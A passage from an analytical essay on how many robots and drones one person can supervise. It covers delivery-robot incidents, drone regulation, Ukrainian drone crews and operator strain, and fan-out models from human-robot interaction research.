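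A human operator does not guarantee safety either. On 23 July 2026, also in Tallinn, a remotely driven taxi collided with another car. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the operator, about 15 km away, had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the intersection. Other traffic hid the taxi from a car coming along the bus lane. Nobody was hurt. Estonian law treats the remote operator of such a taxi as its driver, so it was clear who had been in control.

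In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly got in the way of a man on a mobility scooter and bumped into him. The company said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. It said that software meant to predict where pedestrians were going, so that the robot could give way, had instead made it block the man's path. As in Tallinn, the software handled the situation wrongly and the robot didn't hand over control to a person.

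Two further cases rest on the injured people's allegations. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) reports that a parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship over an incident in a university garage in autumn 2023. She alleges that a robot knocked her down, and Wilkins reports her claim that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist says a robot struck him and that he plans to sue Uber and the robot's operator. If the Arizona account is accurate, the software failed to recognise a person lying in front of the robot, and no supervisor stopped it after the first impact.

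These incidents make it less clear that falling intervention rates are good news. A robot may ask for help less often because it handles crossings better, or because its software now proceeds more often when it should stop. Serve's robots now go faster in crowds and call for help less, which fits either explanation. Publishing collisions and near misses per kilometre alongside interventions would help to tell the two apart.

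Obstructions are less serious but raise a different staffing problem. In late August 2026, several robots belonging to another company, Coco, crowded together on a Chicago pavement. Coco said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). One operator can supervise 20 robots because they rarely need help at the same moment. An error that affects the whole fleet leaves the operator with a queue of robots that need help.

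### One pilot, one drone

American law sets no national limit on how many delivery robots one person may supervise, but it does set a limit for small drones. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules covers commercial drones of up to 55 pounds. Section 107.35 bars anyone from flying more than one at a time, or from acting as the responsible pilot or visual observer for more than one. The FAA can waive this limit, and companies that stage drone light shows depend on such waivers. One pilot can then oversee hundreds of drones, but they follow a rehearsed pattern above an area closed to the public, which is much easier than supervising hundreds of separate deliveries.

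Part 107 also requires either the pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the operator has a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. This is a serious restriction when an inspection or a disaster area stretches for dozens of miles. It also limits automation at a single site. An electricity company can keep a drone in a weatherproof dock beside a substation and program it to photograph the same equipment every morning, which leaves almost nothing for a pilot to do, but the company saves little labour if someone must stand there and watch the drone fly.

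Delivery companies have the same problem over longer distances. Zipline, which started by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, and Wing, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, fly beyond their pilots' sight in the United States under individual FAA approvals. Their drones fly themselves along planned routes and lower packages on a line without landing. The pilot's work is mostly supervisory control, which means watching a map, dealing with alerts, and sending a drone home or to a landing place if something goes wrong.

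A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, and a White House office that began reviewing it on 10 July was still doing so on 3 December. The FAA had already missed a 1 February deadline that President Trump had set by executive order. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute about right of way.

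The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would change who is responsible for a drone flight. According to AirData's summary, Part 107 licenses individual pilots, while Part 108 would apply to organisations and cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds. The drones would mostly fly themselves, with a "flight coordinator" at the organisation overseeing them and intervening when necessary. The proposal does not carry over Part 107's limit of one aircraft per person, and it sets no other fixed ratio of aircraft to people. However, companies that choose the simpler of its two types of approval would be limited to 100 active aircraft for package delivery.

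The final rule may differ from the proposal. Harrison (2026) notes in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not public when the FAA sent it for review. If it keeps the proposal's approach, the number of drones per person will depend on what a company can show about its software and staff. This is sensible in one respect, because no single number suits both an inspection drone over an empty field and a delivery drone over a suburb. But a company that wants to cut wages would help estimate how many drones its own employees can handle.

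The right-of-way dispute is partly about the same division of attention. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone, except near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A supervisor watching many drones on a screen can't look out for a light aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position, so either the drone must detect the aircraft or the aircraft's pilot must avoid the drone. Ryan also mentions a report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

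The European Union regulates drone flights according to their risk. Low-risk flights with drones under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight and no higher than 120 metres, need no prior authorisation. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into a "specific" category, for which the operator usually has to assess the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and get permission from the national aviation authority. A company that wants one pilot to supervise several drones must justify this when it applies for permission. The European approach is therefore closer to the Part 108 proposal than to Part 107, though it relies more on case-by-case assessment.

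European and American regulators still expect a person to be able to intervene. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reviews their guidance on machine learning in aviation and concludes that it constrains learned software with an independent monitor and hard limits, and keeps a human on the loop. The paper's own system coordinates teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision, but only in simulation.

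### Robot dogs, humanoids and the police

Walking robots have fallen in price faster than they have gained autonomy. Boston Dynamics put its four-legged Spot on general sale in 2020 at $74,500. The Chinese company Unitree launched its four-legged Go2 in 2023 at $1,600, its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, and the smaller R1 humanoid in 2025 at $5,900. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. A person uses a handheld controller to set such a robot's direction and speed, while software places its feet and keeps it upright. This makes the robot far easier to drive, but each robot still needs its own operator unless additional software can plan the route and recognise what the robot was sent to find.

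Police forces mostly use robots and drones to observe. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls, and other American forces have since done the same. A pilot launches the drone from a rooftop, flies it to the address and shows officers the scene before they arrive. Ground robots examine suspicious packages or enter buildings where an armed person may be hiding. These robots and drones give officers time and distance, which may let them avoid using force.

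The best-known exception took place in Dallas in July 2016. A gunman who had killed five officers was holding out in a college building. Police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated them, killing him. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone. The case raised the question of when police may kill someone from a safe distance. It raised no question about autonomy, because human operators made every decision.

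American police may use deadly force when an officer reasonably believes that a person poses a serious threat to the officer or others. An officer who operates a robot from another room usually can't claim to be in danger, so the justification must rest on the danger to someone else. In Dallas, the police argued that the gunman would have killed more officers if they had tried to reach him. Deadly force is harder to justify when a suspect is alone and surrounded, because the risk of losing a robot doesn't justify killing someone and the police can often wait.

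Limits on arming police robots vary from place to place. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones, such as tear gas. In November 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Some robot makers have also set limits. In October 2022, six companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, though this does little to stop buyers from attaching weapons later.

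### Why a civilian robot is easier to supervise

Nickerson and Skiena show how the ability to stop helps an operator. In their example, one person looks after three self-driving vehicles that can handle ordinary roads but need remote driving through traffic circles. If the vehicles must keep moving, the operator has to space them so that no two reach a circle at once. If traffic can push them closer together, spacing fails, and the operator has to send them through the city one at a time. But if each vehicle can pull over, it can wait outside the circle until the operator is free, and all three can travel together.

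A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop safely while it waits for a supervisor's answer, but a supply robot in Ukraine seldom can, because a stationary robot in view of enemy drones is an easy target. Even a civilian robot may be unsafe when it stops. If it halts halfway across a road, it is in the path of traffic, and if it halts on a narrow pavement, it can force a wheelchair user into the street. A drone in the air uses up its battery while it waits. A late answer can be dangerous in these cases, so a supervisor can't safely let requests queue.

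Civilian operators also have more reliable connections to their robots. City robots can use commercial mobile networks, which nobody routinely jams, while the Ukrainian navigator Eugene lost his satellite connection about every five metres. Tunnels, tall buildings and overloaded networks still interrupt the signal, but a pavement robot can often wait for it to return.

People sometimes attack delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles pounding one, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filming themselves slamming one onto the pavement. A tipped-over robot can't get up by itself, and a remote operator can't lift it, so the company has to send someone or hope a passer-by helps. Delivery robots still last far longer than robots at the front, which face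 an organised enemy with its own drones. Starship's 9 million deliveries come to about 3,300 for each robot in its present fleet. Even if the company had scrapped nine robots for every one it has now, the average would be more than 300, while supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two trips.

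## The people each robot still needs

A delivery company in Seoul needs one supervisor for more than 20 robots. Ukraine's armed forces need roughly two or three people per drone pilot, counting the pilot. They say that about 80,000 service members take part in drone operations in some way, and operators interviewed for Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimate that 25,000 to 40,000 people fly drones in combat. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch with about 15,000 personnel, also recruit for roughly two other jobs for every pilot job.

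### The crew behind an FPV drone

Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026), in *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life*, interviewed former Ukrainian drone operators, who mostly described crews of two or three people and sometimes four or more. An FPV pilot often wears goggles that show only the drone's camera feed, so the pilot can't see a map, the video from a reconnaissance drone or a colleague pointing at a screen. A navigator watches the same feed on a separate display and tells the pilot where to fly. The drone maker RSI Europe calls the navigator the central figure in the team and says the pilot doesn't need to be its most tactically experienced member.

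A technician keeps the drone and its equipment working. Someone must also handle the explosives, drive the crew to its position and talk to the command post. In a crew of three, people do more than one of these jobs. One veteran recalled flying with the controller in his hands, a phone on his knee and two tablets beside him.

Many strikes also depend on people outside the crew. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes Ukrainian units in which one operator finds a target with a reconnaissance drone, a duty officer authorises the attack and a separate FPV pilot carries it out. If the reconnaissance crew has two members and the FPV crew has three, the strike takes six people, including the duty officer. A unit that relays its radio signal through another drone also needs someone to fly the relay drone.

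This is still a small crew by older standards. Established military drones can need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, according to the British defence institute RUSI. RUSI says Ukraine is an exception in usually having one operator per drone, and that other armies typically use several.

### Five people and three ground robots

The 3rd Assault Brigade's night attack on a Russian bunker took a commander, a navigator and three operators, one for each robot. The robots set off around midnight. According to Washington Monthly, the operators were still steering them at 5 a.m., a few kilometres from the target, when a Russian drone hit two and the explosion destroyed the third.

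Five people had spent about 25 working hours on the attempt. That total excludes the technicians in the unit's maintenance hub and the crew of the drone that escorted the robots after sunrise. The unit says 75 percent of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions. At that rate, a team of this size would spend about 11 working hours for each robot that completes its mission.

Supply and evacuation routes now run for 15 to 20 km through the area that enemy drones can attack. Few ground robots can keep up a steady 15 km/h, which would get them across in 60 to 80 minutes. Bidochko describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in which a robot travelled about 12 km out and 12 km back in 12 hours, an average of 2 km/h. At that pace, a 20 km route takes ten hours in one direction. Operators have to steer around mud, craters, abandoned vehicles, suspected mines and fibre-optic cable left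 on the ground by earlier drones.

Operators can't look away for long, either. Even at 6 km/h, a fast walking pace, a robot moves 17 metres in ten seconds, which is far enough to fall into a crater.

Ground robots need a lot of work before they leave, too. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a technology liaison with Ukraine's Azov Corps says units have to modify "basically every one". Many robots arrive without a Starlink terminal or a thermal camera. Soldiers estimate that around 200 models are in circulation, so the 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten models and fits them with a control board it designed. One manufacturer's finance director says units find it harder to buy a spare battery than a new robot, because the battery needs more levels of approval.

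Even so, using robots takes fewer people than sending infantry. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), the commander of NC13, the unit that attacked the bunker, says that destroying a dugout on foot takes up to eight soldiers, while his unit sends two explosive robots. If staffed like the bunker mission, two robots would need three or four people, all far from the dugout. NC13 claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but that is the number of soldiers its robots replaced, many of whom would have survived.

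### Learning to fly and drive

A Ukrainian military training centre takes 39 days to qualify someone on the Mavic, a basic camera drone, and close to two months for an FPV drone. In the 4th Heavy Brigade, new pilots then join a three-person team and fly under supervision for about three months before they can handle most missions alone, Kyiv Post reports. An FPV pilot therefore needs about five months to become competent. But some deploy much sooner. The Guardian's *‘Drone operators are hunted. You feel it from your first day’* describes a 15-day course for trainees about to go to the front, which probably exists because some units can't wait for better-trained pilots.

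Training for ground robots is less developed. Ukraine opened its first school for ground robot operators in November 2024, and the defence ministry had certified seven private schools by mid-2026. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that experienced instructors are scarce and that the best methods become outdated in about six months. A manufacturer said operators lack the simulators that drone pilots use. One battalion commander had seen crews drive supplies along the same route for half a year, which makes them easy to ambush.

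An army can't quickly fix a shortage of trained operators by spending more. Each experienced operator who becomes an instructor has to leave a crew at the front, months before the trainees are ready.

### Fatigue and psychological injury

The interviews by Skorokhod and colleagues give the most detailed account of the strain on Ukrainian operators. The team interviewed 39 veterans between March and May 2026, 27 of whom had been in combat before they worked with drones. Seven had never carried out strikes, which allowed a rough comparison with those who had.

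One crew began with two-hour turns, in which one person flew while the other changed batteries and inspected the drone. After two months they moved to eight hours on and eight hours off, but they often spent part of their time off making repairs and preparing for the next flight. Operators described broken sleep, eye strain and weight gain from sweets and night work. Most had only two to seven days off after a deployment.

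Most operators said that killing through a screen didn't feel unreal, like a video game, although the researchers had expected that it might. Many shared a radio channel with the infantry and heard the casualties as they happened. Most didn't regard strikes as traumatic, since they believed each one protected their own soldiers. Some found it harder to guide an assault group from above, see it walk into danger and be unable to help. Others struggled with flights to find and identify dead comrades.

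Some veterans did show signs of moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's moral beliefs. The study can't show how common this is. Its participants were volunteers who had already left the military, and most had been keen to work with drones. The study also had no comparison group from other military jobs.

American medical records allow a better estimate, though for a different kind of war. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34 percent lower.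 They were also 35 percent less likely to be screened, so doctors may have missed some cases. Among soldiers who were screened, operators' adjusted scores did not differ significantly from those of other soldiers.

*The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that 41 Israeli drone operators had average depression and anxiety scores below the levels for a diagnosis. Some of them could still have been unwell, and 41 people are too few to estimate how common that is among drone operators.

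Researchers disagree about which work harms operators most. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports more guilt and shame among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only observe. The Ukrainian interviews found no such difference, and some observers wished they could strike. This may be because Ukrainian operators often know the soldiers on the screen and are defending their own country.

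The low PTSD rate among American operators is weak evidence that Ukrainian operators will fare as well. American operators in Iraq and Afghanistan didn't face an enemy that hunted them with drones, while Ukrainian operators describe themselves as priority targets. The United States also wants better data on its own personnel. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the final draft of the annual defence bill ordered a study of PTSD, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and analysts.

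### Points for missions and strikes

Tired crews also have a reason to fly more, because they earn ePoints for supply runs, evacuations and verified strikes. Units spend the points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. In its first year, they ordered 500,000 items worth $1 billion, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд* ("In Brave1 Market's first year, the military ordered a billion in weapons"). That is an average of $2,000 per item.

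By November 2026 the National Guard had accumulated 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) ("The National Guard has accumulated over 1.7 million points for combat results"). A point is therefore worth about $115, and a $12,000 TERMIT costs around 105 points. UNITED24 Media reports that units ordered 323 ground robots in the first two months of 2026, more than the 249 they ordered in all of 2025.

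The scheme's defenders point to speed. Delo.ua says that commanders no longer wait months for supplies, that they can choose what suits their part of the front, and that equipment goes to units that have shown they use it. Bidochko recommends that other armies also tie purchases to verified use.

The government can also steer units' efforts by changing how many points it awards. In December 2026 it decided to give small air-defence units five times as many points for downing a jet-powered attack drone as for downing an ordinary Shahed, according to *В пять раз больше мотивации* ("Five times the motivation") in the Ukrainian outlet Focus (2026). This encourages crews to practise against the jet-powered drones.

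The same change shows how points could distort a decision. Suppose a crew has one interceptor ready and a 50 percent chance of hitting an ordinary Shahed. Attacking the jet drone earns more points on average if the chance of hitting it is above 10 percent. If the two drones would do equal damage, the crew should attack the ordinary one, which it is more likely to stop, but the points would give it a reason to attack the jet drone instead.

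Points could also draw crews away from work that is hard to verify. A video can show an explosion, but it can't easily show that an hour of careful observation kept an assault group alive. A unit short of drones might fly another strike when its infantry needs drones watching over it, or send out a crew that needs sleep. Well-equipped units can also earn more points and exchange them for more equipment, while units that start with little fall behind.

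The points system rewards supply and evacuation as well as killing, officials check the evidence, and soldiers receive equipment for their unit rather than cash. These safeguards protect against false claims and personal greed, but less against a poor choice of target, because the check comes after the strike. Skorokhod and colleagues found that the unit or a higher command usually made decisions about strikes near civilians, which protects against one operator's bad judgement, although the unit also earns the points. The published totals show how much equipment units have ordered, but they don't show whether the points have changed how crews choose their targets.

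### People as a share of the cost

A cheaper robot doesn't reduce the cost of its crew. If a supply run occupies two people for five hours, and each person's time costs the army $20 an hour in pay, food, housing and training, the crew costs $200 per trip.

| Robot price | Trips before loss | Robot cost per trip | Crew cost per trip | Crew's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 2 | $6,000 | $200 | 3% |
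| $12,000 | 18 | $667 | $200 | 23% |
| $6,000 | 18 | $333 | $200 | 38% |
| $3,000 | 18 | $167 | $200 | 55% |

How long the robot survives matters as much as its price. In the first row, halving the crew would save $100 on a $6,200 trip, which is hardly worth the trouble. In the last row, the same $100 is 27 percent of the trip's cost. Halving the crew would become worthwhile sooner for an army with higher wages.

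Ukraine has a more pressing reason to save labour, because it is short of soldiers and training an FPV pilot takes about five months. It may have enough pilots to fly its drones one after another, since the 7 million drones it planned to build in 2026 come to only one new drone every one to two days for each of its 25,000 to 40,000 pilots. Pilots are in shorter supply when many drones must fly at once or each mission takes hours.

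Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, attacks targets 35 to 60 km from the launch site. The flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. A mass raid would normally need a pilot for every drone, but each drone needs its pilot for only a few minutes, to line up the strike. The group now uses route-planning software for the journey, so one pilot can handle up to five bombers.

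## How many robots one person can supervise

A Lasar's Group pilot can handle several bomber drones because each needs help only at the end of its roughly 25-minute flight. If lining up a strike takes five minutes, the pilot can line up five other strikes while one drone is on its way, which makes six drones in all. This works only if the drones arrive at five-minute intervals. If they all arrive together, the last one has to circle near the target for 25 minutes.

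The same arithmetic applies to any robot that works alone for a while and then needs a person. The result is the robot's fan-out, but how many robots one person can run in practice also depends on how much that person must know about each one. In a 2026 experiment, pilots kept reasonable track of five to ten drones they supervised individually. In a 2021 military exercise, one commander with a team of helpers nearby directed about 100 robots by giving orders to groups.

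### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), begin with what happens when an operator turns away from a robot. The robot works well at first, then does worse as it drifts off course or meets an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall below the lowest performance the user will accept. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the situation and give a new instruction. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to time. The share of an operator's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

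attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If a robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the operator can run ten of them. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose a robot can run on its own for 300 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of help. Its attention demand is 30/330, or one eleventh, so its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 11. A robot under remote control, such as a Ukrainian supply robot, has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

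Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, so more obstacles mean a shorter neglect time. If damage and bad terrain cut the neglect time from 300 seconds to 60, fan-out drops from 11 to 3. An operator with 11 robots still needs 330 seconds to help each one once. Each robot now works for only 90 of those seconds, so on average three are working and eight are waiting.

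A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Halving a robot's speed doubles the time before it reaches the next obstacle, which raises the fan-out in the example from 11 to 21. But 21 robots at half speed cover slightly less ground than 11 at full speed. Smarter robots can also take longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine one that runs for a long time unaided but accepts orders only in formal logic, so writing them uses up all the time saved. Sometimes there isn't enough work or room for more robots. Eleven robots on one narrow supply track would block each other no matter how little attention they needed.

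Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command. Their formula is:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time equals neglect time plus any interaction time the robot spends working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time includes all of the interaction time. The formula is then the same as the 2003 one, and the example again gives 330/30, or 11. A delivery robot that waits at the kerb while an operator studies the crossing does no work during the interaction, so its activity time is 300 seconds and its fan-out is 300/30, or 10. The operator can still supervise 11 such robots, but one is always standing still.

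Olsen and Wood changed the formula because neglect time had proved hard to measure. They first put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long the robots ran before getting stuck. The robots ran for much longer than people left them alone in practice. Videotapes showed users redirecting a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, well before it stopped. Users also gave a robot shorter trips when they didn't trust it to get around an obstacle.

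Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots to check, and remembering takes longer when their situations are more varied. If these two steps add 15 seconds to every interaction, fan-out in the example falls from 11 to less than 8. So a fan-out estimate from a test with two or three robots will probably be too high for a fleet of 11.

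### Robots that wait for help

The formula gives an average, which is a good guide only if the robots need help one at a time. Suppose jamming stops all 11 robots at once. The operator starts on the first immediately and reaches the last after 300 seconds, so the average wait is 150 seconds. The operator still does the usual amount of work, 11 interactions of 30 seconds each, so a measure of average workload would not reveal the delays. A delivery robot can usually wait that long, but a supply robot at the front may be destroyed while it waits.

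Average workload can be a misleading guide to how many robots one person can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, measured how long a single robot needed a person's help during each of four tasks. It estimated that ten robots would keep one operator busy for 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. On the easiest task, a robot needed 21 seconds of help in 41 minutes, so simple division would allow one person to supervise more than 100. But the paper warns that its averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait, and it did not test ten robots together.

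Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

When robots never have to wait, this formula is equivalent to the 2003 one. If each robot in the example waits an average of 30 seconds for the operator, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

Part of the waiting time comes from queues, when the operator is busy with another robot, and the rest from problems the operator hasn't noticed. Noticing them requires situational awareness, which means seeing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Operators can lose it through overwork, or through boredom when the robots seem to be managing well.

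Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, mostly trainee or serving officers, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the software, gave the commands to arm and fire. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and an average of 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed the problem. In the busier sessions, counting these delays reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. That would reduce a fan-out of 11 to between 4 and 7.

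More help from software did not always shorten the waits. One version pointed out times when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that needed help immediately. Another version, which armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, performed best, but unnoticed problems still cut capacity by 36 percent. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The long unnoticed waits are stronger evidence, because these participants had only four drones to watch.

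Software can also direct an operator to the robot that most needs help. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on groups of robots, describes a method called Fleet-DAgger that gives priority to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This should help with problems the robot can detect, but it would not have helped the Starship robot that entered a crossing in Tallinn on red, apparently without detecting a problem. The review also notes that Fleet-DAgger assumes a supervisor can switch between robots instantly and that the network causes no delay. Both assumptions make robots' waits for help look shorter than they would be.

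An operator needs some spare time to notice problems and to deal with several calls at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, 11 robots would keep the operator busy all the time, so staying below 70 percent would mean supervising no more than seven, even without jamming.

### What the operator expects of the robot

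Predictions of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, still tend to be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the operator misjudges how long the robot can work alone. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, and the corrected model was more accurate.

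The robots in the example can run unattended for 300 seconds. If their operator trusts them for only 120 seconds, then returns to each one and spends 30 seconds checking it, the operator can manage only five. If the operator trusts them too much and returns after 600 seconds, each robot has been idle for half of that time. With 11 robots, fewer than six are then working on average.

To study such mistakes, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) built a computer game based on an escape room, described in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*. Players send robots to collect coloured keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player must estimate how long each robot will work. The player then can't watch the robot continuously and sees only a projected path and a countdown based on that estimate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*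 (2025) reports that the corrected model again did better in a new test with more uncertainty. These tests are much more orderly than a battlefield, where an operator may have no way to tell whether a robot that has stopped communicating is working, stuck or destroyed.

Armies and companies that buy robots with more autonomy will save little of their operators' time if the operators keep checking the new machines as often as the old ones. To check less often, operators need enough experience to know when a robot will get stuck. That experience is hard to get in Ukraine, where many different models are in use.

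Perkins and colleagues, citing research from 2005, write that in practice each robot still takes at least one person to supervise. That remains true of most Ukrainian ground robots, but in Seoul one person supervises many delivery robots.

### One commander and about 100 robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At its last field exercise, in November 2021, small ground robots and drones searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, cheap even by the standards of Ukraine's ground robots.

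The commander worked in a building with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town from above. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that divided the work into stages. The commander started each stage with a signal that could send out dozens of robots. The commander then gave orders such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes and tried to clear traffic jams themselves.

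Two members of the project team took turns as commander. They had worked on the system since 2017 and typically used its headset interface three to eight hours a week. The exercise therefore tested what experts could do with a system they had helped to build. A soldier with a few weeks' training would probably have found it harder.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3.1 percent, were in the overload range (Adams and colleagues report 3.2 percent). The overload came in bursts. On the day official visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Robots blocked each other near the launch area, and the commander stepped in to free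 them sooner than usual because the visitors were waiting to see them move.

The longest overload came the next day, while the mobile network was failing, and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Each network restart meant restarting every vehicle too. When drones finally took off in strong wind, some began to fall, and the commander could not call the rest back until the system showed their positions again. In another session, the position data was at least 30 seconds late, and a commander described giving orders anyway as "flying blind".

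Choosing robots by hand also overloaded commanders. Many sessions mixed real robots with simulated ones, and the software that allocated robots to tasks did not separate the two. On one occasion the team told a commander to launch only simulated drones. Launching a real one by mistake could have injured people nearby, so the commander couldn't trust the automatic allocation and selected the vehicles one at a time. Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

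None of the reported sessions had one commander directing 100 real robots at once, although several came close enough to make that believable. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated and they were not all out at the same time. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks together, all simulated. In the final session, 110 vehicles went out under two commanders, who divided the town between them.

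The commander also had help. Team members changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Safety spotters stood in the field, another person ran the software that sent the orders, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. When a mock enemy disabled a drone under the rules of the exercise, someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive it. The ratio of one person per 100 robots therefore counts only the commander. With the rest of the staff included, there were far fewer robots per person.

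Other claims about fan-out can mislead in the same way. In *HELP* (2026), a study of robot training, two people supervise 12 robots. One wears a headset and takes over by remote control when a robot gets into trouble. The other walks among the robots, watches for problems and resets the ones that have stopped. The ratio of robots to people is 6 to 1, or 12 to 1 if only the remote operator is counted.

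The OFFSET robots also had an easier job than they would in a war, because printed codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. When a robot read a code, it looked it up in a table, and the right icon appeared in the commander's headset. With real people, someone would have to decide, perhaps from a blurred image, whether a figure in a doorway was a soldier, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors, or a display of how confident the software was, could raise the commander's workload. The researchers had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and robots inside buildings had no connection.

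The workload figures are also weak because the commander's job was largely visual, but the headset had no eye tracker to measure visual workload. The team instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. If watching 100 vehicles takes more visual effort than watching one, the estimates are too low. Stress had the opposite effect, because a raised heart rate was read as physical effort. The study is reasonable evidence that an expert can give orders to a very large group for a couple of hours without constant overload, but it did not test how much the commanders knew about individual robots.

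### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FleetScape*, with far fewer drones. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, wore mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature city. Their simulated drones inspected five buildings by themselves, photographing 532 points on the walls. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, took manual control of any that lost satellite positioning, and changed routes to speed up the work. Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

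Three times in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why, and about the progress of the inspection. A score of 1 meant every answer was right.

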